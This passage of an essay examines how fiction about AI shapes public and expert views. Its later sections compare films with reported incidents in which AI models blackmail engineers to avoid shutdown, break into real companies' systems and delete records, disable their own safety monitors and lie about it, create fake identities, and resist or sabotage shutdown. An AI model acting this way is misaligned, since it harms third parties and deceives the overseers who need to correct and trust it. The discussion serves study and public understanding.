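The results are relevant to AI because they show that the obvious guess about a story's effect can be wrong. Most research on AI fiction has examined whether it makes people more afraid of AI or less supportive of it. If AI films work as *The Hunger Games* did, they might change what people think it is acceptable to do to an AI company while hardly changing their opinion of AI. In *Terminator 2*, for example, the heroes break into the company whose research will lead to Skynet and blow up its laboratory. No experiment has tested whether AI films have this effect.

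### Whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms

Several experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a different objection to stories about AI wiping out humanity. They thought such stories distract the public from problems that already exist. One academic complained that the stories in books by Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. Experts wrote those stories, so better advice would not address this complaint.

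Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using news headlines rather than films, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines and texts in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. A control group read no headlines.

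The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first of the three experiments and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

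This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at the wrong thing, but it does not cover institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could shift towards distant risks even if no member of the public worries less about present ones. Unlike a survey respondent, who can rate every risk as serious, a regulator with twenty staff has to choose which ones to work on. A two-hour film with characters and music may also affect people differently from five headlines, because it could be more absorbing or easier to dismiss as invention.

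### Before and after, with nobody to compare

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which was not an experiment, compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

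The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the band around 50 percent to the band around 70 percent. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and is the better guide because the median could only move by a whole band. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers' answers changed most, with 9 of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it.

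There was no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed without the talk. After listening to a speaker for an hour, people may feel some pressure to agree with him when they answer the same question again. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If some of those 40 left early because they were unconvinced, the remaining answers would exaggerate the effect. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93 percent of those surveyed already thought the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Asking another audience the same questions before and after a talk on a different subject would have shown how much answers change without the argument.

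Campaigners for AI safety have often used the same design. *AI x risk in the news* reports that articles and videos from outlets including *The Economist*, CNN and Fox News raised people's average estimate of the chance of human extinction by about 4 to 8 points. *The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication* describes a similar study that compared people's answers before and after they all saw the same material. Such tests can rank articles, but some of each rise may come from asking the question twice.

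One of these tests used something close to expert-written fiction. In a small pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute article based on a parable by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In Cotra's original, a child inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell honest candidates from those who only pretend to be honest. The parable accurately depicts one way in which AI could become misaligned, and it does not involve robots. After reading the article, 52 percent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. But people who have just read a warning may feel they ought to report some concern, and this study also had no control group, which could have read a summary of *The Terminator* instead.

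### The comparison nobody has made

No known experiment has compared fiction about AI made with expert advice to fiction made without it. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people a film about a rogue AI. Recent researchers have varied other things. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, describes a test of whether using human terms for AI in briefing papers about its risks affects readers' views.

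| Experiment | People | What chance decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Carpenter | 1,000 Americans | Film questions before or after the questions on weapons; the "killer robots" label | No overall effect; heavy viewers more opposed after a reminder |
| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936 Americans | One of four texts and one of four choices of picture | Hopeful text 0.18 points above frightening text; film images alone no effect |
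| Appel and colleagues | 56 students | Film about a friendly robot or a film without one | Clearer idea of robots, still present after 16 days; no overall change in willingness to use one |
| Jones and Paris | 550 Americans, many of them students | *The Hunger Games* or nothing | Armed rebellion 7 points more justified; trust unchanged |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Type of headline, or none | Catastrophe seemed more possible; no consistent fall in concern about present harms |

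The study closest to the missing comparison tested texts on specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly gave each of them one of four passages. One, by Stuart Russell, who later came up with *Slaughterbots*, set out the problem of controlling AI. Another, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, was a vivid scenario of the near future, like *AI 2027*. The others were an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies, and a magazine article that did not mention extinction.

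None of the passages changed opinions significantly more than the others, though readers found Russell's the most convincing. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each passage, so Field could have detected only a very large difference. The readers were also experts, the people least likely to learn about AI from a short text. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that a dramatic scenario persuades experts better than a sober argument.

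Experiments on other subjects suggest that format matters as well as content. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two trials, one on cuts to science funding and one on cyber-attacks on satellites, in which an AI program tailored interactive scenarios about the future to each participant. In both trials, these made the danger feel closer than a scenario written by experts did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. On satellites, they also shifted attitudes to policy by about half a standard deviation more than the experts' scenario did. A third group wrote about something unrelated. Subtracting the interactive scenarios' advantage over the experts' text from their advantage over this group implies that the experts' text alone moved attitudes by only about 0.13 standard deviations on satellites and hardly at all on science funding, so expert writing was evidently not enough to make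 a scenario persuasive.

The right experiment would hold the story constant and change only what the expert changed. *Ex Machina* could provide roughly this kind of comparison, though no adviser is known to have proposed either version. Alex Garland cut a scene that shows the world as Ava perceives it. A researcher who had that scene could show half an audience the film with it and half the film without it, then ask both groups what a machine like Ava would want and which signs of danger they would look for. Researchers without that footage could make their own. In 2026, *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* described a test of AI-generated video against long and short texts. The video did not do as well as the researchers had expected, but the test shows that a small team can now produce two versions of a scene that differ by a single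 line.

### One more film after decades of films

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would have the same trouble detecting cultivation as the 2020 panel, because it would measure only the effect of one more exposure on people who have already had many. Similarly, giving one extra cigarette to half a group of lifelong smokers would have almost no effect on their lungs, but that would not show that smoking is harmless. The control group in Bingaman's experiment saw no picture of a Terminator that day, but nearly all of its members had grown up in a country where the *Terminator* films were famous.

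Young and Carpenter's finding that a reminder had no overall effect could therefore mean that films never influenced most people's views of autonomous weapons, or that films influenced them so long ago that a reminder adds nothing. If the second explanation is right, people who know a story well should change their views less when they encounter it again. Jones and Paris checked this with *The Hunger Games* and found that people who already knew the series changed their views about as much as people who did not. Their estimate was too imprecise to settle the question, and a series that had been popular for only a few years is a poor comparison for half a century of fiction about rebellious computers.

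The experiments suggest that a single exposure has more effect when people know little about a subject. In the two scenario trials, the satellite scenario shifted attitudes far more than the science funding scenario. Most people had never considered the satellite issue, while science funding had received about thirty times as much news coverage. At Harvard, newcomers changed their views but experts did not. A repeat of Bingaman's 2020 experiment would therefore probably find smaller effects now.

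A more ambitious experiment could use many films instead of a single clip. For example, researchers could pay two random groups to watch one film a month for a year, with AI villains for one group and other villains for the other, and question both groups again a year after that. Some people would drop out, and the rest could watch films like *The Matrix* on their own. The experiment would also miss most adults' first exposure to stories about machines turning on their makers, which happened in childhood.

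## Interviews: how people use films when they think about AI

Experimenters could only add one more exposure to what people had already absorbed from decades of films. Interviewers can learn what people absorbed by letting them talk about AI and noting when they mention a film.

### Sixty students in Budapest

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, excluding STEM students and anyone working in IT. They held 30 interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 30 with different students between October 2024 and February 2025.

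The students first imagined a very bad future and a very good one involving AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they really expected. Nader's survey could not separate imagined futures from expected ones, because someone who ticked "take over the world" may have been making a forecast or remembering a film.

Students easily imagined bad futures, mostly in terms of films. One described a world in which "everything is in flames, and you're running away" while people fight robots, then said it was probably from a film whose title they didn't know. Another answered "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a title as shorthand this way, expecting the interviewer to know the plot. Many thought first of *The Terminator*. Vicsek and Pinter do not list *2001*, *WarGames* or *Ex Machina* among the titles students mentioned.

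When people use a film as shorthand, it is hard to tell what they understand. "Like the Matrix" describes an outcome, machines ruling people, but not how the machines came to want it. The students' other themes, such as dictatorship by machines and people having nothing left to do, are also outcomes. One student mentioned *WALL-E* (2008) to describe people sitting at home all day while robots do everything. The film also has a good example of misaligned AI, a ship's autopilot that defies its captain because it is still obeying an old secret order. The answer that Vicsek and Pinter quote mentions only the idle people.

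Students described good futures much more vaguely. One said that "healthcare and education would be much better" and that every country would be safer. Others imagined robots that cook and clean, or a house that obeys spoken commands. The few films they mentioned as hopeful were odd choices, because in *Elysium* (2013) the rich live in orbit and leave everyone else on a ruined Earth, and in *Her* the operating system finally leaves the man who loves it. Some students had borrowed the pleasant early part of a film and ignored what came after.

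Most students did not expect the bad futures to happen as filmed. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Students typically thought the films exaggerate a real problem and that a milder version could happen. They also understood that film-makers exaggerate because a story needs conflict to attract an audience.

Interviewees usually placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. That timing may be right for a war against robots, but it could also make any loss of control seem remote. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 17 months after the last interview.

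### Influence on people who don't watch

Fifteen of the 60 students liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without being asked, including at least 35 who did not like it. Eight students said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another knew about AI takeovers only from friends and internet jokes.

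If film plots reach almost everyone through jokes and headlines, heavy and light viewers of science fiction may hold similar views even though fiction has influenced both. The surveys that compared these groups could therefore have missed that influence. The case for expert advice is also weaker, because a joke about a film is unlikely to include an adviser's correction to the script.

But people can mention a film without having been influenced by it. A student who is already worried about AI may say "Terminator" because the interviewer will understand it at once. Asking people to imagine the worst also makes them more likely to think of films. The figure of 50 out of 60 therefore shows only how readily films come to mind, and since all 60 were students in one city, it doesn't show how common this is in the population.

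### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the vivid bad futures and the vague good ones the "AI futures imagination gap". They argue that popular culture, and science fiction in particular, gives people plots for bad futures but very few for good ones. More than half of the students said a bad future was easier to describe. Some who said the opposite may have been expressing a hope. One found a good future easier to imagine partly because "I want it to happen".

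A score for support of AI would not show this gap. A student could like AI and expect it to be mostly useful, yet be able to describe only a robot uprising when asked where it might lead. Films might have shaped what this student can picture without changing the student's opinion of AI.

The interviews are better evidence that the gap exists than that films caused it. People may find disaster easier to describe than contentment, whatever films they have watched. Asking the same students about a technology that rarely appears in films would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

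Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who cannot picture a good future will be unable to argue for one, leaving politics to deal only with preventing harm. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that lead to it. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for *Slaughterbots*, has run a contest for stories set in a plausible, good 2045. *AI 2040*, from the team behind *AI 2027*, attempted something similar. Such stories might help people picture a good future, but a reader could enjoy one without learning how an AI system becomes misaligned.

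The 25 scholars interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* wanted realistic stories more than ambitious ones. They all thought the usual portrayal of AI as either a threat or a cure for everything was unhelpful, and the paper concludes that these stories mislead the public. But the scholars were describing other people's beliefs, and the Budapest students had mostly discounted the extreme plots for themselves. A few had become more positive about AI in reaction to the films' gloom.

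Films were somewhat less important in the second round of interviews. In 2021 and 2022 several students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which they did not consider real AI. By the second round many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The first group had often assumed that AI would not make real art for the foreseeable future, while some in the second feared that it was already taking over artists' work.

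After using AI, some students thought that a chatbot already speaking so fluently made the films more believable, while others thought the chatbot showed how much the films exaggerated. Using AI did little to help them imagine a good future, since they mostly described more of the conveniences they already had.

### Films as illustration in British focus groups

British researchers had earlier studied how people use fiction when they discuss technologies other than AI. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. Half the groups began with genetically modified crops and half with stem cell research, and most then discussed the other subject and nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small things. Participants named more than 40 books and films.

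| Technology | Where people's ideas mostly came from | Level of worry |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Fiction, such as *Star Trek* | Lowest |
| Stem cells and cloning | News, with many references to films | In between |
| GM crops | News, with hardly any fiction | Highest |

If science fiction were the main cause of public fear, the order would be reversed. When the researchers pressed people for fiction about GM crops, some could name only *Jack and the Beanstalk*. People worried about GM crops because they distrusted the companies selling them, cared about what they ate and remembered mad cow disease. They evidently did not need a film to imagine a bad outcome, which counts against the idea that the students in Budapest needed *The Terminator* to do so.

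People used films to illustrate a worry and real events to justify it. Someone might mention *Brave New World* to explain what cloning could lead to, but when others asked why it might really happen, people gave reasons from history, including the drug thalidomide, Nazi atrocities and the invasion of Iraq. People sometimes also referred to fiction to mock a fear, as when one woman said the phrase "Franken foods" made her laugh because it was so ridiculous.

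People's circumstances affected how they interpreted similar images. Most groups found tiny robots funny or looked forward to their medical uses. A group of Muslim women, the only group with strong reservations about nanotechnology, instead recalled fictional machines that identify people on sight, and connected them with the suspicion Muslims had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001. By contrast, one teenager knew that the robots take over in *I, Robot* but was mainly impressed that its cars park themselves.

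Only one of the 20 groups clearly confused fiction with fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and thought a human clone would think the same thoughts as the original and blink at the same moment. After the researcher explained the science, they decided films had misled them and asked scientists to teach people like them.

Two people in another group drew a more accurate lesson from *The Boys from Brazil*, on which the biologist Derek Bromhall advised. The film reassured them because it suggested to them that upbringing matters, so nobody could reproduce Hitler by copying his genes. They were right, although there is no evidence that the point came from Bromhall.

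The students and the focus groups both used films as shorthand and doubted the plots, but the British participants could support their worries with real events. In 2021 a Hungarian student had few such events to cite about AI, which may be why the students relied so heavily on films. The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release had more events to cite and relied less on films.

In *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, Kitzinger (2010) interviewed scientists and policymakers, who often blamed science fiction for public resistance to new technology, and found little good evidence for the claim. Blaming films allowed them to dismiss people's concerns as irrational without answering them. Carpenter's interviews with campaigners and observations in Geneva suggest that defenders of autonomous weapons dismissed concerns in much the same way, by blaming *The Terminator*. Vicsek and Pinter raise the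 related possibility that people will dismiss a real problem with AI because it sounds like a film.

### Researchers who grew up with HAL

People who build AI or study its dangers have also described how films influenced them, and they often mention *2001*. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, saw it on Swedish television as a teenager. He said in Sloan Science and Film's *The Spark* that it had drawn him into certain areas of science. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, traces his interest in machine intelligence to a childhood fascination with HAL, according to Liberty Science Center's *Yann LeCun*.

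David Stork, who edited a book of essays about HAL, wrote in a piece published by the chip company Rambus that seeing the film as a boy "helped lead me to a career in pattern recognition". Garfinkel reported that by 1997 Stork was one of the main researchers working on computer lip-reading. Stork does not claim that HAL's lip-reading gave him the idea, but if it did, Kubrick's decision to overrule Clarke and keep the scene unexpectedly helped scientific research.

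Such memories are selective. Interviewers ask people who already love the film, often for an article about it, and don't interview the many who loved HAL but went into other fields. An adult looking back may also choose the film that makes the best story. LeCun and Stork might have gone into computing without the film.

Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard looked for this influence more systematically in *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study based on interviews with 20 AI researchers in Britain. Dillon (2022) explains in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* that claims of a story directly inspiring an invention are rare and often turn out to be wrong. Clarke, for example, is supposed to have invented the communications satellite in a story, but he proposed it in a letter to a magazine.

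Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard found less direct influences. One researcher wanted to become an expert in cognitive robotics largely because of Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Another said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team want a cooler interface but had not given them their ideas. Researchers also had to know *The Terminator* to explain to the public why their work was nothing like it. At a major British research centre, two common rooms are named after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a hint that she should read them.

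Twenty interviews can show these kinds of influence but not how many researchers each one affects. *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (Stanway, 2022) used two surveys to measure this connection in astronomy, where the evidence had previously been anecdotal. A similar survey of AI researchers could ask about particular films and include scientists in other fields for comparison.

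A film's influence on someone's career is also different from what they learn from it about danger. Sandberg and LeCun both see HAL as misaligned. Sandberg says HAL is "just trying to do what it's supposed to do" and is dangerous because it receives contradictory orders and doesn't understand that killing the crew is worse than other ways to resolve them. In AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun called HAL a case of "value misalignment", in which a machine pursues its objective without constraints such as a rule against killing people.

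They probably did not learn this from the film alone. The film shows HAL killing to prevent its disconnection, but not why it made the mistake that alarmed the astronauts. Sandberg's explanation, that HAL had contradictory orders, matches Clarke's novel, which he knows. Both men had also worked in or near AI for years, and researchers already had a name for the problem when they spoke. They may have relied more on their expertise to understand HAL than on the film to understand AI. Although they agreed about HAL, they did not have the same worries. Sandberg studied human extinction professionally, while LeCun has often dismissed predictions that AI will cause it.

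For many researchers, HAL was something to aim for. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram said in *'2001 A Space Odyssey' 50 Years On* that HAL was for a long time "the legendary version of what you were trying to build in AI". Sandberg recalled that the field did not take the risks of AI seriously until the late 1990s, some thirty years after the film's release, because researchers thought their own machines were too stupid to be dangerous. In 1997, Garfinkel asked leading researchers how close they were to HAL, focusing on whether a computer could talk, see, read lips and understand. He raised the danger mainly in his last line, a joke that nobody should threaten to turn such a machine off.

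## Comparing the stories with the behaviour of real AI systems

In 1997 Garfinkel could compare only the abilities of real computers with HAL's, because none had misbehaved as HAL does. AI companies have since published many cases of their systems disobeying, cheating and breaking into other people's computers. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) discussed killer AI in films on an episode of NPR's *Cineplexity* whose headline ended "Hollywood saw it coming", which is much truer of some films than of others.

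### What the companies have reported

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional workplace scenarios, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that year in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Each model was doing a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to find hidden information on an invented target. It was told that it had no internet access, but somebody had set up the exercise wrongly and left the connection open.

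Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared its name with the invented target, and deleted some of the company's records. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It stopped at once when it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points, it usually carried on.

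Anthropic blamed recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. In July the company had given a more forgiving explanation, that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

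In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. However, when researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more willing to admit that it might have done harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

OpenAI's cases of October 2026 did include a false statement. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing software. Somebody had earlier told it not to send messages during a search of the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts. Another agent, while moving a program, removed the program's safety monitor to match the version it was copying, then told the user that it had not done so.

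OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had seen several other agents launch software with the monitoring switched off.

Other reports are closer to a film plot. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded during cybersecurity tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had set up their own message board.

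These cases are the worst that the companies found and chose to publish. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe as the four incidents. A film about AI usually has one machine, which goes wrong, so comparing films with published incidents makes the films look more accurate than they are.

### Six fictional machines and the real ones

| System | Cause of the trouble | Malice or misdirected goal | Consciousness | Deception | Resistance to being switched off | Human responsibility |
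|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, *2001* | Conflicting orders in the novel; none given in the film | Misdirected goal | Calls itself conscious | Hides the purpose of the mission | Kills the crew | Officials gave it orders that clashed |
| WOPR, *WarGames* | Cannot tell a game from a war | Misdirected goal | No sign of it | None intended, though its simulated missiles fool NORAD | Locks its operators out | Officials gave it the missiles and left a telephone line open |
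| Skynet, *The Terminator* | Decides that people are a threat | Malice | Yes | Its robots pass as people | Starts a nuclear war (in the sequel) | The military put it in charge of everything |
| Ava, *Ex Machina* | Captivity | Neither; wants to be free | Yes, in Garland's view | Wins Caleb's trust in order to escape | Helps to kill Nathan | Nathan imprisoned her and made manipulation the test |
| The Entity, *Dead Reckoning* | Escapes its makers, with little explanation | Hostile, with unclear goals | Characters call it self-aware | Imitates voices and invents enemy ships | Works against anyone who might destroy it | Governments built it and compete to own it |
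| Agent-4, *AI 2027* | Training gives it goals that nobody intended | Misdirected goal | Plays no part | Secretly sabotages safety research | Keeps its makers' trust so that they leave it running | Officials and executives ignore the warning in the race ending |
| Real agents, 2025–26 | Tasks pursued too far; unclear or clashing instructions | Misdirected goal | Plays no part in the companies' explanations | In some cases | In some tests | People set up tests wrongly and gave ambiguous instructions |

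Deception, resistance to shutdown and careless people appear in almost every row, including those for *The Terminator* and *Dead Reckoning*, which had no known advisers. A thriller about a machine can hardly do without them, since an honest computer that lets its owners switch it off would make a weak villain. The works differ more over what causes the trouble and whether the machine is malicious or conscious.

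Of these stories, *WarGames* most closely resembles a real incident. When David asks WOPR whether it is playing a game or doing something real, it replies, "What's the difference?" Mythos 5 encountered signs that it was on the real internet and wrote several times that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. Anthropic later edited the evidence to make it more obvious that the model was in the real world, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was beyond doubt. The Claude models also got out through an internet connection that should not have existed, much like the open telephone line in the film.

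WOPR also keeps going after everyone else wants to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence helps a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its earlier tests had not caught.

HAL illustrates the risk of trusting what a machine says. It boasts that "no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023) while concealing the purpose of the voyage. Similarly, Anthropic's July report relied too much on a model's description of itself, and the OpenAI user had to discover that an agent's denial was false.

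The differences are just as clear. No company has reported a system that became conscious, came to hate people and turned on them. The real agents did not kill anyone. They were mostly doing office work or exercises, such as repairing a testing system or copying code, and no hit film is about work like this. The closest story is *AI 2027*, in which an early AI hides its failure at a task to get a better rating. The real agents are also easier to improve than fictional ones. In *The Terminator*, no engineer gets to release a better-behaved version of Skynet. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models did something severely harmful about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The lower rate is still alarming.

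### The case that the stories distort

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about misaligned AI for decades, but he objects to using films to think about it. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply was about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Writers invent events to make a good story, so even many films about rebellious computers are not a sample of how real computers behave.

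Yudkowsky also set out the other side's case, that nobody claims the films are true and that a writer who tries to picture the future has already done some thinking that others could use. This is a good defence of films as illustrations, which is how most people in the British focus groups used them, but a poor one if films determine which dangers people consider in the first place. A person whose ideas of AI disaster come from the cinema will think of a war against robots, and probably not of an agent that silences a security alert because someone once told it to stop sending messages.

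Yudkowsky does not reject stories altogether. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, includes a long story about an AI that escapes and wipes out humanity.

The best-known general criticism of AI stories is a 2018 review, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, from the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the review asked why Western stories mostly show aggressive figures like the Terminator, while Japanese ones more often show a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon. It also criticised films such as *Ex Machina* for sexualising female robots. The reviewers thought stories paid too much attention to machines in human form.

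That last complaint fits *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* well, but not HAL, WOPR, the Entity or Agent-4, which have no human bodies. The agents that broke into real companies had none either. The review also called for more varied stories to secure public confidence in the technology's potential, which is a different aim from accuracy. More films about friendly robots might have raised confidence in AI, but they would not have prepared anyone for the break-ins of 2026.

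Isabella Hermann, who studies science fiction and politics, made a related argument in *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020) and in later work. Films about AI are dramas for human audiences, so film-makers give machines human motives and independence regardless of what real technology can do. A machine that takes over the world makes a good plot, but Hermann thinks people who take it literally get a false picture of AI and overlook the harm that governments and companies do with it, such as surveillance and discrimination.

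One part of this argument is out of date. In 2020 a machine that acted for hours without supervision was still mostly a plot device, but the Claude models in the September assessment worked for between about 10 and 34 hours without human intervention. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also provided evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe draw the public's attention away from present harms. Hermann's scepticism about the takeover plot has held up better, since none of the published incidents involved a system trying to rule anyone.

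Defenders of *AI 2027* could reply that their scenario predicts no takeover attempts in 2026, because Agent-5 behaves well until its robots can run the factories. We would also expect no attempts if AI were safe, so their absence supports neither view. For now, the takeover part of *AI 2027* rests on argument alone, though the earlier parts of the story are easier to check.

People who expect AI to be extremely dangerous also complain about humanlike villains. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called thinking of superintelligence in human terms "a most fecund source of misconceptions". Baker also cites Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's survey of 300 works, which found that the hopes and fears in them often differ from what AI can do. Skynet is the clearest example of a humanlike villain among the six, since it reacts to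 people as a frightened and ruthless person might. A viewer who has learned to watch for a machine becoming self-aware would have seen no danger in an agent tidying up code.

### Machines that have read the stories

Language models learn from large amounts of text, including science fiction and discussions of it. This complicates the comparison, since a real system might resemble Kubrick's HAL because the character was in its training data.

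Anthropic's researchers think something like this happened in the blackmail tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, which did not prepare it to act as an agent with tools. When the model faced an unfamiliar dilemma, it fell back on what it had learned earlier from general text, treating the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what an AI in such a story would do. The researchers think it most likely learned these expectations from science fiction.

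The researchers have two pieces of evidence. The model misbehaved more when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was playing a character. When they trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, it misbehaved less, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, training on a large set of such stories and of documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

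This is good evidence that admirable fictional AIs improve a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that villainous ones caused the bad behaviour, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause. A direct test would compare two models, one trained with stories about rogue AI and one trained without them. The researchers also put much of the blame on gaps in their own company's training, so they are not simply blaming fiction for the company's problem.

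If they are right, the films helped to cause the blackmail as well as predicting it. *From Homer to HAL* (2019), a University of Cambridge article about the Royal Society review, had already quoted a researcher who hoped that more varied stories would influence "the language and data that feeds into actual AI systems". Anthropic has now done this deliberately, by training AI systems on stories written by AI.

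Fiction cannot explain everything real AI systems do, however. No well-known film shows an AI silencing an alert because of an old instruction about chat messages. Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause.

Researchers at the University of California found that models sabotaged the shutdown of other models in tests. They suggested a similar explanation, that the models might be copying the human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers (Fortune, 2026). A team at Google DeepMind had found that scheming almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of a goal, but Dawn Song, one of the California researchers, told Fortune (2026) that her team's prompts had not done so. Protecting another model in a laboratory test is much simpler than the bargaining between the two countries' AIs in *AI 2027*.

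The film blog The Illusion of Depth (2025) compared the scenario *AI 2027* with *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart. "Hang on; I've seen this movie," the blogger wrote. He suggested that the danger might be real, as writers had warned for decades, or that AI researchers might have absorbed the same films as everyone else. Because of the second possibility, a resemblance between an expert's scenario and an old film is weak evidence that either is accurate.

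### The case that the stories sharpen

The best argument in the stories' favour concerns the conflicting orders that HAL receives in Clarke's novel. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined a similar conflict. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro some maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. If the model obeyed, it could not hand in its answers.

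| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it went straight ahead |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7 percent |
| It might see a shutdown message and must comply | 84 percent |
| Allowing the shutdown mattered more than any other instruction | 100 percent |
| The same, and that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100 percent |

In the runs where it did not go ahead, the model often tried to save or submit its work and occasionally tried to disable the shutdown. When the shutdown came after the model had finished the problems, the model always complied.

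These results support half of Clarke's explanation. Conflicting instructions caused the trouble, and ranking them clearly removed it, so mission control might have saved the crew by telling HAL which order came first. The results don't support the other half, in which HAL mistakes disconnection for death and fights to survive, because the threat of being wiped made no difference.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) had a less comforting result in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of trials even when explicitly told not to. Google DeepMind's researchers had tried the wording from an earlier version of this work and found it less effective than their own, so small changes in wording evidently matter a great deal.

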